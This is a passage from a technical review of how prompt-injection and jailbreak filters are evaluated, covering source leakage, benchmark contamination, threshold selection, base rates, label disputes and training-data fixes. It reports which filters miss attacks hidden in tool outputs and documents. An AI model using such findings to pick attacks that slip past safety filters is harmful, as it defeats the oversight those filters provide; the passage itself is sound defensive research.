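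In a further experiment, Fomin removed all 14 flagged features, and the average AUC on the mixed sources fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, which weakens the case against them. He concludes that other features can replace them, and he explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Sources with a single label can't explain the whole gap either. When Fomin held out each of five sources that contain both malicious and benign prompts, accuracy still fell by 3.4 to 22.2 points, with an average of 12.5. This excludes BIPIA, which is 95% malicious and would have raised the average to 41.1. Recognising a prompt's source isn't enough to label it when the source is mixed, so the probes must also have learned patterns that separate attacks from harmless prompts within one source but don't carry over to others. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from sources that label similar prompts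 differently.

### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and the last on Gemma. All seven reuse the same sources and change only how the probe learns from them.

| Remedy | Change in held-out-source result, points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to identify the source | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source | −1.75 |
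| Give prompts from large sources less weight | −1.0 |
| Do the same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 flagged features to zero | +0.7 |

The second remedy improved results by 21.4 points on one source, LLMail, and lowered them by 34.4 on another, InjecAgent. Removing 16 directions chosen at random changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify the source must also help to detect attacks. This makes sense, since an attack hidden in a tool's output looks different from an office email partly because they come from different sources and partly because one is an attack.

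For the first remedy, Fomin found no setting that both improved accuracy and gave stable results from run to run, though he doesn't claim to have tried every setting.

### How far to trust the held-out-source test

Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. His main finding lowers the scores of his own probes, so it seems unlikely to serve his employer directly, and he has published the code. His affiliation matters more when he compares the probes with other filters. At the same false-positive rate of 3.0%, the probes caught 60.4% of attacks hidden in other text and Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%, but Llama Guard 3 was not designed to find such attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, which it was designed to detect, while the probes caught 63.9%.

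The same paper shows that such comparisons can depend heavily on the instruction given to the competing model. Fomin also prompted Llama 3.1 to judge prompts itself, using four different instructions. Depending on the instruction, Llama caught between 11% and 93% of the hidden attacks, and its false-positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. The main comparison uses the instruction that caught 11%. An instruction with three worked examples caught 46% at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, which makes Llama a much stronger competitor, though still behind the probe's 68%.

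The test also depends on which sources are in the pool. If two were built in the same way, holding out one leaves a similar one in the training data. This seems to be true of AdvBench and HarmBench. Accuracy on the two together was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time and 44.6% when he held out both. For attacks hidden in other text, accuracy was almost the same whether he held out one source at a time (62.3%) or the whole category (61.6%).

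Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, used a stricter version that holds out one source of attacks and one source of benign prompts together. Six attack sources and four benign ones make 24 tests. Each test contains both attacks and benign prompts from sources the probe wasn't trained on, so a single probe has to separate them and scores from different probes don't need to be pooled.

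Fomin notes that the procedure needs one training run per source, which takes minutes for a linear probe but could be very expensive for a guard model, and that it measures the gap without closing it. No fixed set of test prompts, whether from familiar or new sources, can measure how well a filter will do against an opponent who adapts to it.

### Near-copies in the training and test sets

Reworded copies of the same request can make a test too easy, even when all the data comes from one source. AdvBench has about nine wordings of each request. If a developer trains on a random 80% of it, the chance that none of the other eight wordings of a test prompt are in the training data is 0.2⁸, or about three in a million. The test then mostly measures whether the filter detects new wordings of requests it was trained on. The certified recall of 100% in the work on erased prompts came from 120 AdvBench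 requests split in this way.

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a technical report from the developers of a commercial filter, describes a way to keep near-copies of a prompt from appearing in both the training and test data. The developers group prompts that share about 80% of their overlapping five-character sequences and keep each group on one side of the split. Testing with and without the grouping gives an estimate of how much the copies contributed to the filter's score. The headline results come from the ordinary split, and the grouped split serves as a check.

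Copies of a prompt can also appear in different sources, as they do among the benign prompts in Fomin's pool. Holding out one source leaves the copies in the others, although he writes that his test eliminates this leak. A probe tested on Dolly, for example, may have trained on some of the same stock instructions in another benign source. The probes' false-positive rates on unfamiliar benign text are therefore probably a little higher than he reports.

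Narendra checked for this before choosing sources. He compared each source with all the others of the same class, and accepted it only if it passed two tests:

- At most 5% of its prompts share a run of 13 consecutive words with the other sources.
- At most 5% have a close paraphrase there, according to a model that scores the similarity of sentences.

The second test is needed because two collections can contain the same jailbreak template in different words. But the audit covers only the prompts that Narendra used to train and test his probes. The probes read the activations of guard models such as WildGuard, and the audit did not compare the test sources with those models' training data.

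Near-copies within a test set also make it look larger than it is. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors on a public release of jailbreaks, in which one family repeated a single request with different strings of characters added to the end. A detector could catch or miss the whole family depending on whether it recognised that one request. The researchers replaced the family with 850 different requests, each with an added string, and also tested the same requests without the strings to see whether a detector reacts to the request or to what the attacker added.

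### When a public benchmark is in the training data

Developers who train on public prompts may also train on parts of the benchmarks that buyers use to compare filters. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this overlap for PIGuard, a small prompt injection filter whose training data is public. The data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark that hides attacks in emails, tables and code.

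Liu ran 15 such filters on BIPIA and on the output of software tools in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, setting each filter's threshold to flag 1% of the benign inputs in each test. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, more than any other filter, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, where it was among the worst. The filters' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01.

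BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half to prevent this. PIGuard's training data include 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none of those in the test half. The 95.1% figure is for the test half only, and it rises to 97.9% when both halves are included. The separation made the test only slightly harder, because the attacks in both halves were written in the same way and placed in the same kinds of email and table. PIGuard's training data also include about 31% of BIPIA's clean emails.

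In another comparison, Liu tested whether training on an attack's wording helps PIGuard catch it in an unfamiliar setting. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but as short, standalone prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside product names in the records of a simulated shop. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. The second group had only nine attacks, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that training on the wording helped.

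The best filter on both sets of tool outputs, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of attacks in AgentDojo and 100% in the shop records. Liu searched the five of its training datasets that contain attacks planted in documents and tool responses, and found no attack from any of the benchmarks, though the search could detect only exact copies. Liu concludes that a filter works on inputs that have the same form as its training data. The evidence is consistent with this conclusion, but the filters also differ in other ways, and only two of the 15 had published enough data to audit.

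Most developers of guard models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. They can write new prompts instead, as Young (2025) did in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Young tested ten guard models on about 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones, and gives both results for nine. These are five of them:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
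|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The two sets have very different proportions of harmful prompts. Nearly 40% of the public prompts are safe, compared with ten of the 145 new ones, and models generally find safe prompts easier. That doesn't explain the drop for Qwen3Guard, though. It was right on 49 new prompts, and at most ten of those were safe, so it caught between 29% and 36% of the harmful ones. By the same arithmetic, it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. (These are approximate, because the paper's list of sources adds up to 100 more prompts than its stated total.)

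It is much less clear that leakage caused the drop. The public jailbreaks and requests are mostly blunt, while many of the new prompts present a request as business or research. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, and one example in the paper asks what protects against social engineering, which many annotators would call safe. Old prompts of this kind might have been just as hard. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination, and puts the margin of error for the new prompts at 8.2 points.

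A cleaner experiment would have people write new prompts following the same instructions as an existing benchmark, with the same topics, styles and share of safe prompts. If a filter did worse on the new prompts than on the benchmark, leakage would be a much more likely explanation.

### Thresholds chosen on the test set

A tester can also improve a result after training by trying many thresholds on the test prompts and reporting the best score. Goehausen and Sousa call this double-dipping, because the tester uses the same prompts to choose the threshold and to score it.

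In Fomin's results, the best threshold for a held-out source ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Using 0.5 for every source gave an overall F1 of 79.3, and the best single threshold gave 84.8. On BIPIA alone, the best threshold raised F1 by 17 points. Someone deploying the filter could not count on that improvement, because finding the threshold requires labelled prompts from the source that is supposed to be unfamiliar.

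The proper method is to choose the threshold on prompts separate from the test set and then keep it fixed. Goehausen and Sousa divide their data into five parts, test on each in turn, and choose each threshold using only some of the remaining data. The five thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, but F1 on the test parts stayed between 98.5 and 98.7, so the threshold evidently mattered little when training and test prompts came from the same 16 benchmarks. When they compare their filter with a competitor's, however, they adjust the threshold on the test prompts to match the competitor's false-positive rate, and they warn that this slightly overstates their own results.

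Liu also set each filter's threshold using the same benign prompts as the test, which Liu says favours the filters. Here the bias strengthens the main finding, because PIGuard caught only 2.1% of the AgentDojo attacks even with this advantage.

Besides setting thresholds, a team may use test results to change the training data or choose between versions of a filter, and each choice fits the filter a little more closely to the test prompts. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) used 50 generated prompts to guide the design of successive versions of a small filter. The final version, which combined three networks, had an F1 of 92 on those prompts. One of the three networks had scored 87 on them, but only 67 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The team acknowledges the small sample and some leakage, and reports the JailbreakBench result for that reason. Fomin's figures for the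 Gemma and Qwen models have a milder form of the same flaw, because he chose which layer to use by its accuracy on held-out sources.

### The share of harmful prompts

A test can mislead if it contains far more harmful prompts than real traffic does, even when the prompts are new and the threshold is fixed. Suppose a filter with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checks 10,000 prompts.

| | Balanced test | Traffic with 1% harmful |
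|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Safe prompts | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Safe prompts flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 16% |

The filter makes the same errors at the same rates in both columns. But in the second, 495 of the 590 flagged prompts are harmless, so someone who reviews the flags will find about five false alarms for every harmful prompt. In general, if π is the share of harmful prompts, R the recall and F the false-positive rate,

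precision = πR / ( πR + (1 − π)F )

F1 depends on precision, so it changes as well. The table gives the results for the same filter on test sets with different shares of harmful prompts:

| Prompts | Share harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 benchmarks in *Gate AI* | 73% | 98% | 97 |
| XSTest | 44% | 94% | 94 |
| ToxicChat | 7.1% | 59% | 73 |
| Traffic with 1% harmful | 1% | 16% | 28 |
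| Traffic with 0.1% harmful | 0.1% | 2% | 4 |

The 73% follows from Goehausen and Sousa's report that flagging every prompt in their collection would give an F1 of 84.4. Flagging every prompt in a balanced test set would give 66.7. An F1 in the eighties can therefore be excellent on one test set and worthless on another.

The same effect distorts average F1 scores. Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, compared guard models and ranked them by their mean F1 on three test sets, including XSTest and ToxicChat. A filter with identical error rates on these two sets would score 94 on XSTest and 73 on ToxicChat, so a low F1 on ToxicChat does not necessarily mean that a filter handles real users' messages badly. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity, which developers can put into the formula along with the share of harmful prompts in their own traffic.

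If 1% of traffic is harmful, a filter with 95% recall can wrongly flag at most about one safe prompt in 2,000 and still reach 95% precision. Most test sets are far too small to confirm a rate that low. A filter that allowed all 250 safe prompts in XSTest could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1.2%, by the same 95% bound used earlier for DistilBERT. Ruling out a rate above one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 safe prompts with no false alarms.

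Those 6,000 prompts also need to resemble what the filter will see in use. Liu measured false alarms on 7,504 passages from emails, web pages and software documentation, and on harmless tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 3.8% of the passages, 30% of the outputs in AgentDojo and 67% of those in the simulated shop. PIGuard flagged 9.4% of the passages and 29.5% of the AgentDojo outputs, including a message containing only a notice that a password had been updated. An agent usually reads several outputs to complete a task, and one false alarm can stop it, so even with no attacker present, PIGuard would have interrupted 60% of the tasks.

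## How much do wrong or disputed labels matter?

Some labels are wrong because the annotator misread the prompt and would change the label on a second look. Others depend on the policy, so rereading the prompt can't settle a disagreement about them. For example, "Tell me a joke about men" is harmful under a policy against jokes about groups of people, but safe under one that only covers requests for dangerous help.

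### How prompts get their labels

The usual way to label prompts is to write a policy, have several people apply it to each prompt, and take a vote. For WildGuardTest, the test part of WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 1,725 prompt-answer pairs. They kept the majority label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because "unsure" was an option. They then ran GPT-4 on the same items and manually inspected its disagreements with the annotators.

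Researchers often report agreement as kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the κ scale of annotator agreement, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. WildGuardTest's κ was 0.55 for whether a prompt was harmful, 0.50 for whether an answer was harmful, and 0.72 for whether an answer was a refusal. If harmful and safe labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so a κ of 0.55 means two annotators agreed on about 78% of prompts.

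Voting helps if the disagreements are independent mistakes. Annotators who are each right 87% of the time would agree about 78% of the time, and a majority of three would be right on about 95% of prompts. But this calculation assumes that every prompt has a right answer and is equally hard. If the disagreements are about policy, the vote only records which view was more common among the three people who labeled the prompt.

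*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA labelled the predecessor of Aegis 2.0. A team of 12 annotators supplied at least three judgements for each conversation and agreed about 74% of the time, a plain percentage that isn't comparable with κ. Their instructions included asking whether a text made them feel uncomfortable. Project leads regularly rechecked a sample and sent back corrections, which should make a team more consistent but also draw its labels towards the leads' reading of the policy.

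Language models now do much of the labelling. GPT-4 labelled the model-generated part of WildGuardMix's training data, and its labels matched the human majority on 92% of prompts and 82% of answers in a check of 500 items. The harm labels on the prompts from user logs came from OpenAI's moderation filter, so WildGuard was trained partly on another filter's output.

Developers also have models vote on labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels samples from nine safety datasets under one set of categories, because the original datasets use different names and rules. Three models label each conversation, and the label is kept only if all three agree on both the verdict and the categories. They agreed on 20,133 conversations, and human annotators reviewed the disputed ones. All three models can still make the same mistake, and under this procedure no person would review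 it.

### The same doubtful prompts, labelled both ways

NVIDIA's annotators could also choose "Needs Caution" for conversations without enough context to judge, and they did so for roughly one example in eight. Ghosh and colleagues then trained two versions of Llama Guard on the data. They counted "Needs Caution" as unsafe when training the version called Defensive and as safe when training the one called Permissive. The paper describes no other difference between the two, so comparing them is a good test of how doubtful labels affect a filter.

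Tasawong and colleagues later ran both on the six test sets from their keyword study:

| Test set | Permissive, recall | Permissive, precision | Defensive, recall | Defensive, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 60.9% | 88.6% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| OR-Bench | 89.9% | 43.6% | 98.0% | 38.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 89.4% | 66.8% | 95.6% | 52.5% |
| ToxicChat | 71.0% | 72.0% | 90.1% | 56.5% |
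| XSTest | 80.7% | 76.3% | 89.0% | 70.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 87.0% | 77.0% | 90.6% | 71.1% |
| Average | 79.8% | 70.7% | 90.1% | 61.3% |

Changing the label on the doubtful examples halved the average share of harmful prompts missed, from 20.2% to 9.9%, but lowered precision by about nine points. Average F1 hardly changed (73.6 and 71.8). On ToxicChat, where about 7% of messages are toxic, the false-positive rate inferred from the figures rose from about 2% to 5%.

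The relabelling seems to have moved the filters' dividing line between safe and unsafe without changing what they learned about harm. Ghosh and colleagues also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUC, needs no threshold. The two versions scored almost the same, with 0.844 and 0.847 on OpenAI's moderation set, 0.699 and 0.703 on ToxicChat, and 0.941 for both on NVIDIA's own test set. Changing the threshold of either version would therefore probably reproduce most of the other's behaviour.

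Which version scores higher depends on who labelled the test. In NVIDIA's results, Defensive had a higher F1 than Permissive on the company's own test set (0.85 against 0.76), while Permissive had the higher F1 on OpenAI's (0.77 against 0.68).

### A third label for disputed prompts

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that labels each text safe, unsafe or controversial, where "controversial" means that whether the text is safe depends on context or on the application's policy. Whoever deploys the model chooses whether to count controversial texts as unsafe (a strict reading) or safe (a loose reading).

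The training data had few controversial examples, so the Qwen team produced more in these steps:

1. Split the training data, about 1.19 million examples, into two halves.
2. Train two models on one half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one tends to say "unsafe" and the other "safe".
3. Have both models label the other half, and mark the examples on which they disagree as controversial.
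4. Swap the halves and repeat.

(The report contradicts itself on which proportion produces which model. It first finds that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, and then says that the strict model was the one trained with extra safe examples.)

*DT-Guard* (2026) uses a similar idea, relabelling examples as "Borderline" when repeated votes split two to one. Both methods find examples that models label inconsistently, but these are not always the examples that people dispute. Model labels may vary for a prompt that is just badly written, and may be consistent for one that two companies would treat differently.

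The two readings of Qwen3Guard's largest model, with eight billion parameters, give very different F1 scores:

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Neither reading is better overall, but on three of the sets the choice changes F1 by 12 to 15 points. The choice also matters in other languages. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same model averages 87.1 with the loose reading and 78.9 with the strict one. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set in the Qwen team's own report, the strict reading does much better, with 92.1 against 74.8 for the English prompts.

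The Qwen team suggests that the benchmarks' labels differ mainly on prompts. Some builders let a borderline prompt through and rely on the chatbot to answer it safely, while others want it blocked. The labels differ much less on answers, because an answer either contains harmful text or doesn't.

The report's headline average of 90.0 for this model uses whichever reading scores better on each test set, which is a form of choosing the threshold on the test data. With either reading fixed in advance, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, an older guard model in the same comparison.

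A rival can also use the choice between strict and loose scores to make Qwen3Guard look worse. *HaloGuard 1.0* includes only the strict scores for Qwen3Guard in its results table. It reports that its larger model leads the best competitor on ToxicChat by 8.9 points, but the lead over Qwen3Guard's loose score is 1.7 points.

A middle label does seem to help the developer. The Qwen team also trained its four-billion-parameter model without one, and that version scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. With the label, the loose reading scored 80.9 on ToxicChat and the strict reading scored 90.9 on Aegis. But the team doesn't report scores for the two-label version with its threshold adjusted for each set, so some of this gain may be possible without the middle label.

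### Mistakes in the training labels

Correcting labels made much less difference than switching between the strict and loose readings. After adding the controversial label, the Qwen team used a larger model to help correct annotation errors throughout the training data. Average F1 on prompts rose by 0.5 points with the strict reading and 1.1 points with the loose one.

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, found a similarly small effect after changing many more labels. Six university students relabelled 1,275 training prompts from WildGuardMix, chosen because a group of three classifiers put their chance of being harmful between 35% and 65%. More than one student labelled 225 of the prompts. Without seeing the original labels, the students wrote a sentence on what the user wanted in each prompt and rated its harm on a four-point scale. Half of the annotations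 took less than a minute.

The students' labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of the prompts. But on the prompts that more than one student labelled, agreement between students was only κ = 0.55, which means two students would have disagreed on up to about 22% of them. Most of the changed labels may therefore reflect how hard these prompts are to judge, so the 27.5% can't be used as an error rate for WildGuardMix, especially for its easier prompts.

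Ferrao and colleagues then trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels. The new labels raised average F1 on other datasets from 80.0 to 81.1. Adding the students' descriptions of what the user wanted raised it by about as much again, to 82.2.

The "write" example suggests why a filter can tolerate so many wrong labels. The word occurred in 60% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the safe ones, and added 1.79 to the log-odds of harm. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of each pile, "write" occurs in 55% of the prompts labelled harmful and 15% of those labelled safe, and adds

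ln(0.55 / 0.15) = 1.30

The evidence is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Random mistakes in both directions partly cancel out, and the label changes in Ferrao and colleagues' data were nearly balanced, with 15.2% of the prompts changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. In the Aegis experiment, however, all the doubtful labels changed in the same direction, and the filter's verdicts shifted that way too.

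### Mistakes in the test labels

Wrong labels in a test set directly change the score. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful, but 50 of them are safe. A perfect filter flags the other 950 and passes these 50, so its measured recall is 95%.

If *e* is the share of harmful labels that are wrong, R is the filter's true recall, and F is the share of the mislabelled safe prompts that it flags, then

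measured recall = (1 − e) · R + e · F

If 5% of the prompts labelled harmful are actually harmless, a filter with a true recall of 95% that passes all of those mislabelled prompts has a measured recall of 90.25%. It appears to miss 97.5 prompts per thousand, but more than half of those are label errors. For a filter with a true recall of 60%, label errors would make up only about an eighth of the apparent misses. Label errors therefore matter most when comparing the best filters.

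A very high score on such a test is also suspicious. A filter with a measured recall of 98% flags 980 of the 1,000 prompts, so at least 30 of the prompts it flags are safe. The filter may have learned the habits of the people who labelled the benchmark, which is easy if it was trained on other prompts they labelled.

### A developer rechecks its own misses

Astroware AI, which makes HaloGuard, argues that most of its filter's apparent misses are errors in the benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a review of 1,420 failures from two rounds of testing on English benchmarks. Reviewers checked each failure against the company's constitution, its written policy on what is harmful or allowed. They judged that 731 failures (51.5%) were benchmark errors, 648 (45.6%) were real mistakes by the filter, and 41 (2.9%) were too ambiguous to decide.

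The reviewers blamed the benchmark for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false alarms. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 90.9 to 95.3. The effect on the larger model is harder to assess because the report gives its original miss rate as 7.7% in one table and 9.6% in another.

The company judged its own product by its own rules. In its account of the review, it doesn't identify the reviewers or specify whether they were people or language models, or whether they knew what the filter had decided. But it accepts nearly all the false alarms as real errors by the filter, which a company only trying to improve its numbers might not have done.

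A more serious problem is that the reviewers checked only failures. If a benchmark labels a safe prompt harmful and HaloGuard flags it, the false alarm counts as a success. Nobody rechecked those cases, so corrections could only remove errors from the filter's record. The report calls its corrected figures conservative because the review didn't reach every failure (in one round it covered 74% of the misses and 63% of the false alarms). The true error rates could be lower for that reason, but they could also be higher because of the unchecked successes.

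Many of the examples are also policy disputes rather than mistakes, including the joke about men and a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Both are safe under Astroware's constitution, and many people would agree. But Ferrao and colleagues' annotators rated a request for an insult about someone's hairy back "Completely Harmful". The constitution also covers only requests for harmful help, so an abusive message that asks for nothing is safe under its rules, but a benchmark for toxic language would reasonably label it harmful.

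Astroware attributes the uneven split to annotators erring on the side of calling borderline prompts harmful. Ferrao and colleagues' annotators, however, changed slightly more labels from safe to harmful than from harmful to safe. They relabelled difficult training prompts instead of benchmark failures, so their result doesn't refute Astroware's figures, but it suggests that the direction of the errors depends on the dataset and on who rechecks it. A fairer review would give outside annotators a random mixture of the filter's successes and failures, hide the original labels and the filter's verdicts, and have them apply the benchmark's policy and Astroware's separately. Labels that are wrong under both policies would count as errors, and those that are wrong only under Astroware's would count as disagreements about policy.

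## Which changes to the training data help?

When the Qwen team and Ferrao and colleagues corrected doubtful labels, F1 rose by only about a point. Other changes to the training data look more promising, but developers often introduce them together with a new model or a new loss, so a better score doesn't prove that the data helped. The clearest test is to train the same filter with and without the change, as Dixon and colleagues did for identity terms and Kramár and colleagues did for long inputs.

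Some promising ideas have not been tested this way. Kumar and colleagues did not retrain their filter without the erased copies, and the evidence for Aegis 2.0's varied safe answers comes from comparing different models. Fomin compared matched probes and found that none of his seven fixes closed the held-out-source gap, but all seven reused the same prompts. The remedies below mostly add new prompts or new labels.

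### Safe texts built around wrongly flagged words

The most direct remedy for a false alarm is to find the word that causes it and add safe examples containing that word. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, automated this for a prompt injection filter, also called InjecGuard, which they built on DeBERTa:

1. Train the filter on 20 public datasets and some generated attacks.
2. Run it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each one the filter flags is a mistake.
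3. Have GPT-4o-mini write harmless texts around random combinations of one, two or three flagged tokens.
4. Check the texts with a language model, add them to the training data, and train a new filter from scratch.

They generated 1,000 texts this way. The list of sources for the final training set includes 762 of them, about 1% of the data.

How the filter classifies a token by itself is weak evidence of how it treats that token in a sentence, because models can be overconfident about fragments. But choosing the wrong token does little harm here. If the filter flags "book" by itself but not in a sentence, the developer has only added another harmless request for history books to the training data.

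To measure false alarms, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 safe prompts. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in safe text, then had GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise remove the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 prompts containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and people checked that all the prompts were harmless.

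The ablation retrains the filter with parts of the data missing, which separates the effect of the safe texts from that of the generated attacks. Each of the last two columns is an average over two test sets.

| Training data | NotInject prompts flagged | Other safe prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Public datasets, safe texts | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
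| Public datasets, generated attacks | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Public datasets, generated attacks, safe texts | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Adding the safe texts reduced the false alarm rate on NotInject by 14 percentage points when the training data left out the generated attacks and by 23 points when it included them. The filter did not catch fewer attacks in either case. Li and Liu report one result for each version, so the small gains in attacks caught could be due to chance, but the drop from 121 false alarms to 43 is unlikely to be.

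Li and Liu added 435 generated attacks because formats such as CSV files and web pages were rare among the attacks in their data, but they did not generate matching safe files. The added attacks raised false alarms on NotInject by 11 points. Adding only attacks can create this kind of shortcut, although false alarms on the other safe prompts fell slightly.

The safe texts helped more when Li and Liu retrained the filter from scratch. When they instead continued training the existing filter with those texts, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject. For comparison, they tried an older method that suppresses shortcuts during training. It reduced false alarms on NotInject almost as much as the safe texts did, to 13.3%, but the share of attacks caught fell from 76.0% to 65.5%.

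### How many safe texts to add

Adding more safe texts eventually costs recall:

| Safe texts generated | NotInject prompts flagged | Other safe prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 71.1% |

Going from 1,000 texts to 2,000 removed 18 more false alarms on NotInject and hardly changed the false alarm rate on other safe prompts, but the filter then missed another 6% of attacks. The "write" example has the same trade-off.

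Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these test sets, so the reported result is slightly inflated. A developer would need to choose the number using separate prompts, and the best number would probably differ for another filter.

### Does the improvement carry over?

NotInject is an easy test for this remedy because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test prompts and the added safe training texts, following the same instructions. Part of the gain may come from the filter learning how GPT-4o-mini writes harmless sentences around odd words. The added texts helped much less on difficult safe examples from PINT, a test set made by the security company Lakera, where false alarms fell from 12.1% to 8.9%.

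The next table compares the finished filter with others. The first three columns give the share of NotInject prompts that each filter flagged, by the number of attack words in the prompt.

| Filter | One word | Two words | Three words | PINT attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 8.9% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 86.4% | 68.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 88.5% | 8.7% |
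| Lakera Guard | 9.7% | 7.1% | 20.4% | 96.4% | 12.0% |
| PromptGuard | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 16.9% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 92.2% | 66.0% |

InjecGuard and GPT-4o have the best balance of the six. Llama Guard 3 rarely flags anything here because its developers did not design it to find injections. InjecGuard has an advantage on BIPIA because its training data include examples from the benchmark's training set.

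The 2026 study of surface heuristics used the same three-word prompts and found nearly the same rate for ProtectAI v2, but Lakera Guard's rate was 58.5%, almost three times as high as in the table. Lakera Guard is a commercial service, so the company may have changed the model or its threshold in the meantime. PromptGuard 2 flagged only 11.5%, a large improvement on the first version, but without a matched comparison we can't tell whether new training data caused the improvement.

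PIGuard appears to be a later name for InjecGuard, and both training sets contain 1,116 examples from BIPIA. PIGuard did badly on tool outputs in Liu's tests, so training on safe sentences written around suspicious words evidently did not teach it to classify that kind of text.

### Safe and harmful prompts for one application

A developer who knows where a filter will run can generate training data for that setting. Kholkar and Ahuja did this in *CAPTURE* (2025) for assistants that answer questions about shopping, Covid, films, shares, travel and Python programming. They started with 30 real questions in each field and had GPT-4o expand each set to 100. GPT-4o then added either a malicious instruction or a harmless follow-up containing words from NotInject. The training data had 1,274 attacks and 339 safe prompts.

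CaptureGuard consists of three filters, one for each of three fields, trained on generated prompts and InjecGuard's public datasets. On new prompts from the same generator, these filters missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of safe prompts.

CaptureGuard did less well on other tests. It flagged 21.0% of NotInject, compared with 12.7% for InjecGuard, even though its training prompts borrowed NotInject's words. Li and Liu's filter flagged 24.8% after training on the public datasets alone, so the data for specific applications seem to have helped a little, though the comparison is approximate because different teams trained the filters. CaptureGuard also caught only 54.8% of the attacks in BIPIA, compared with 68.3% for InjecGuard.

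The benchmark's results for InjecGuard need checking. In five of the six fields, InjecGuard reportedly missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of safe prompts. Swapping its labels would make it almost always right in those fields. FMOPS, another filter in the study, reportedly flagged nothing in any field, but it flagged 94% of NotInject in Li and Liu's tests. The most likely explanation is that Kholkar and Ahuja's evaluation code misread some filters' labels, although they don't discuss this possibility.

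### Borderline safe prompts

A developer can add many kinds of borderline safe prompts, as in WildGuardMix, instead of targeting particular words. Islam and Surdeanu trained filters of two sizes on WildGuardMix and on two other datasets, then tested them on XSTest. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Training data | 86 million parameters | 304 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 72.7 | 77.1 |
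| Aegis 2.0 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 85.6 | 92.9 |

A filter that flagged every prompt in XSTest would score 61.5, so the gaps are larger than they look. The borderline prompts could plausibly explain WildGuardMix's lead, especially since some of them follow XSTest's list of types. But WildGuardMix also differs from the other datasets in size, sources and labels, so this comparison can't isolate the borderline prompts' effect.

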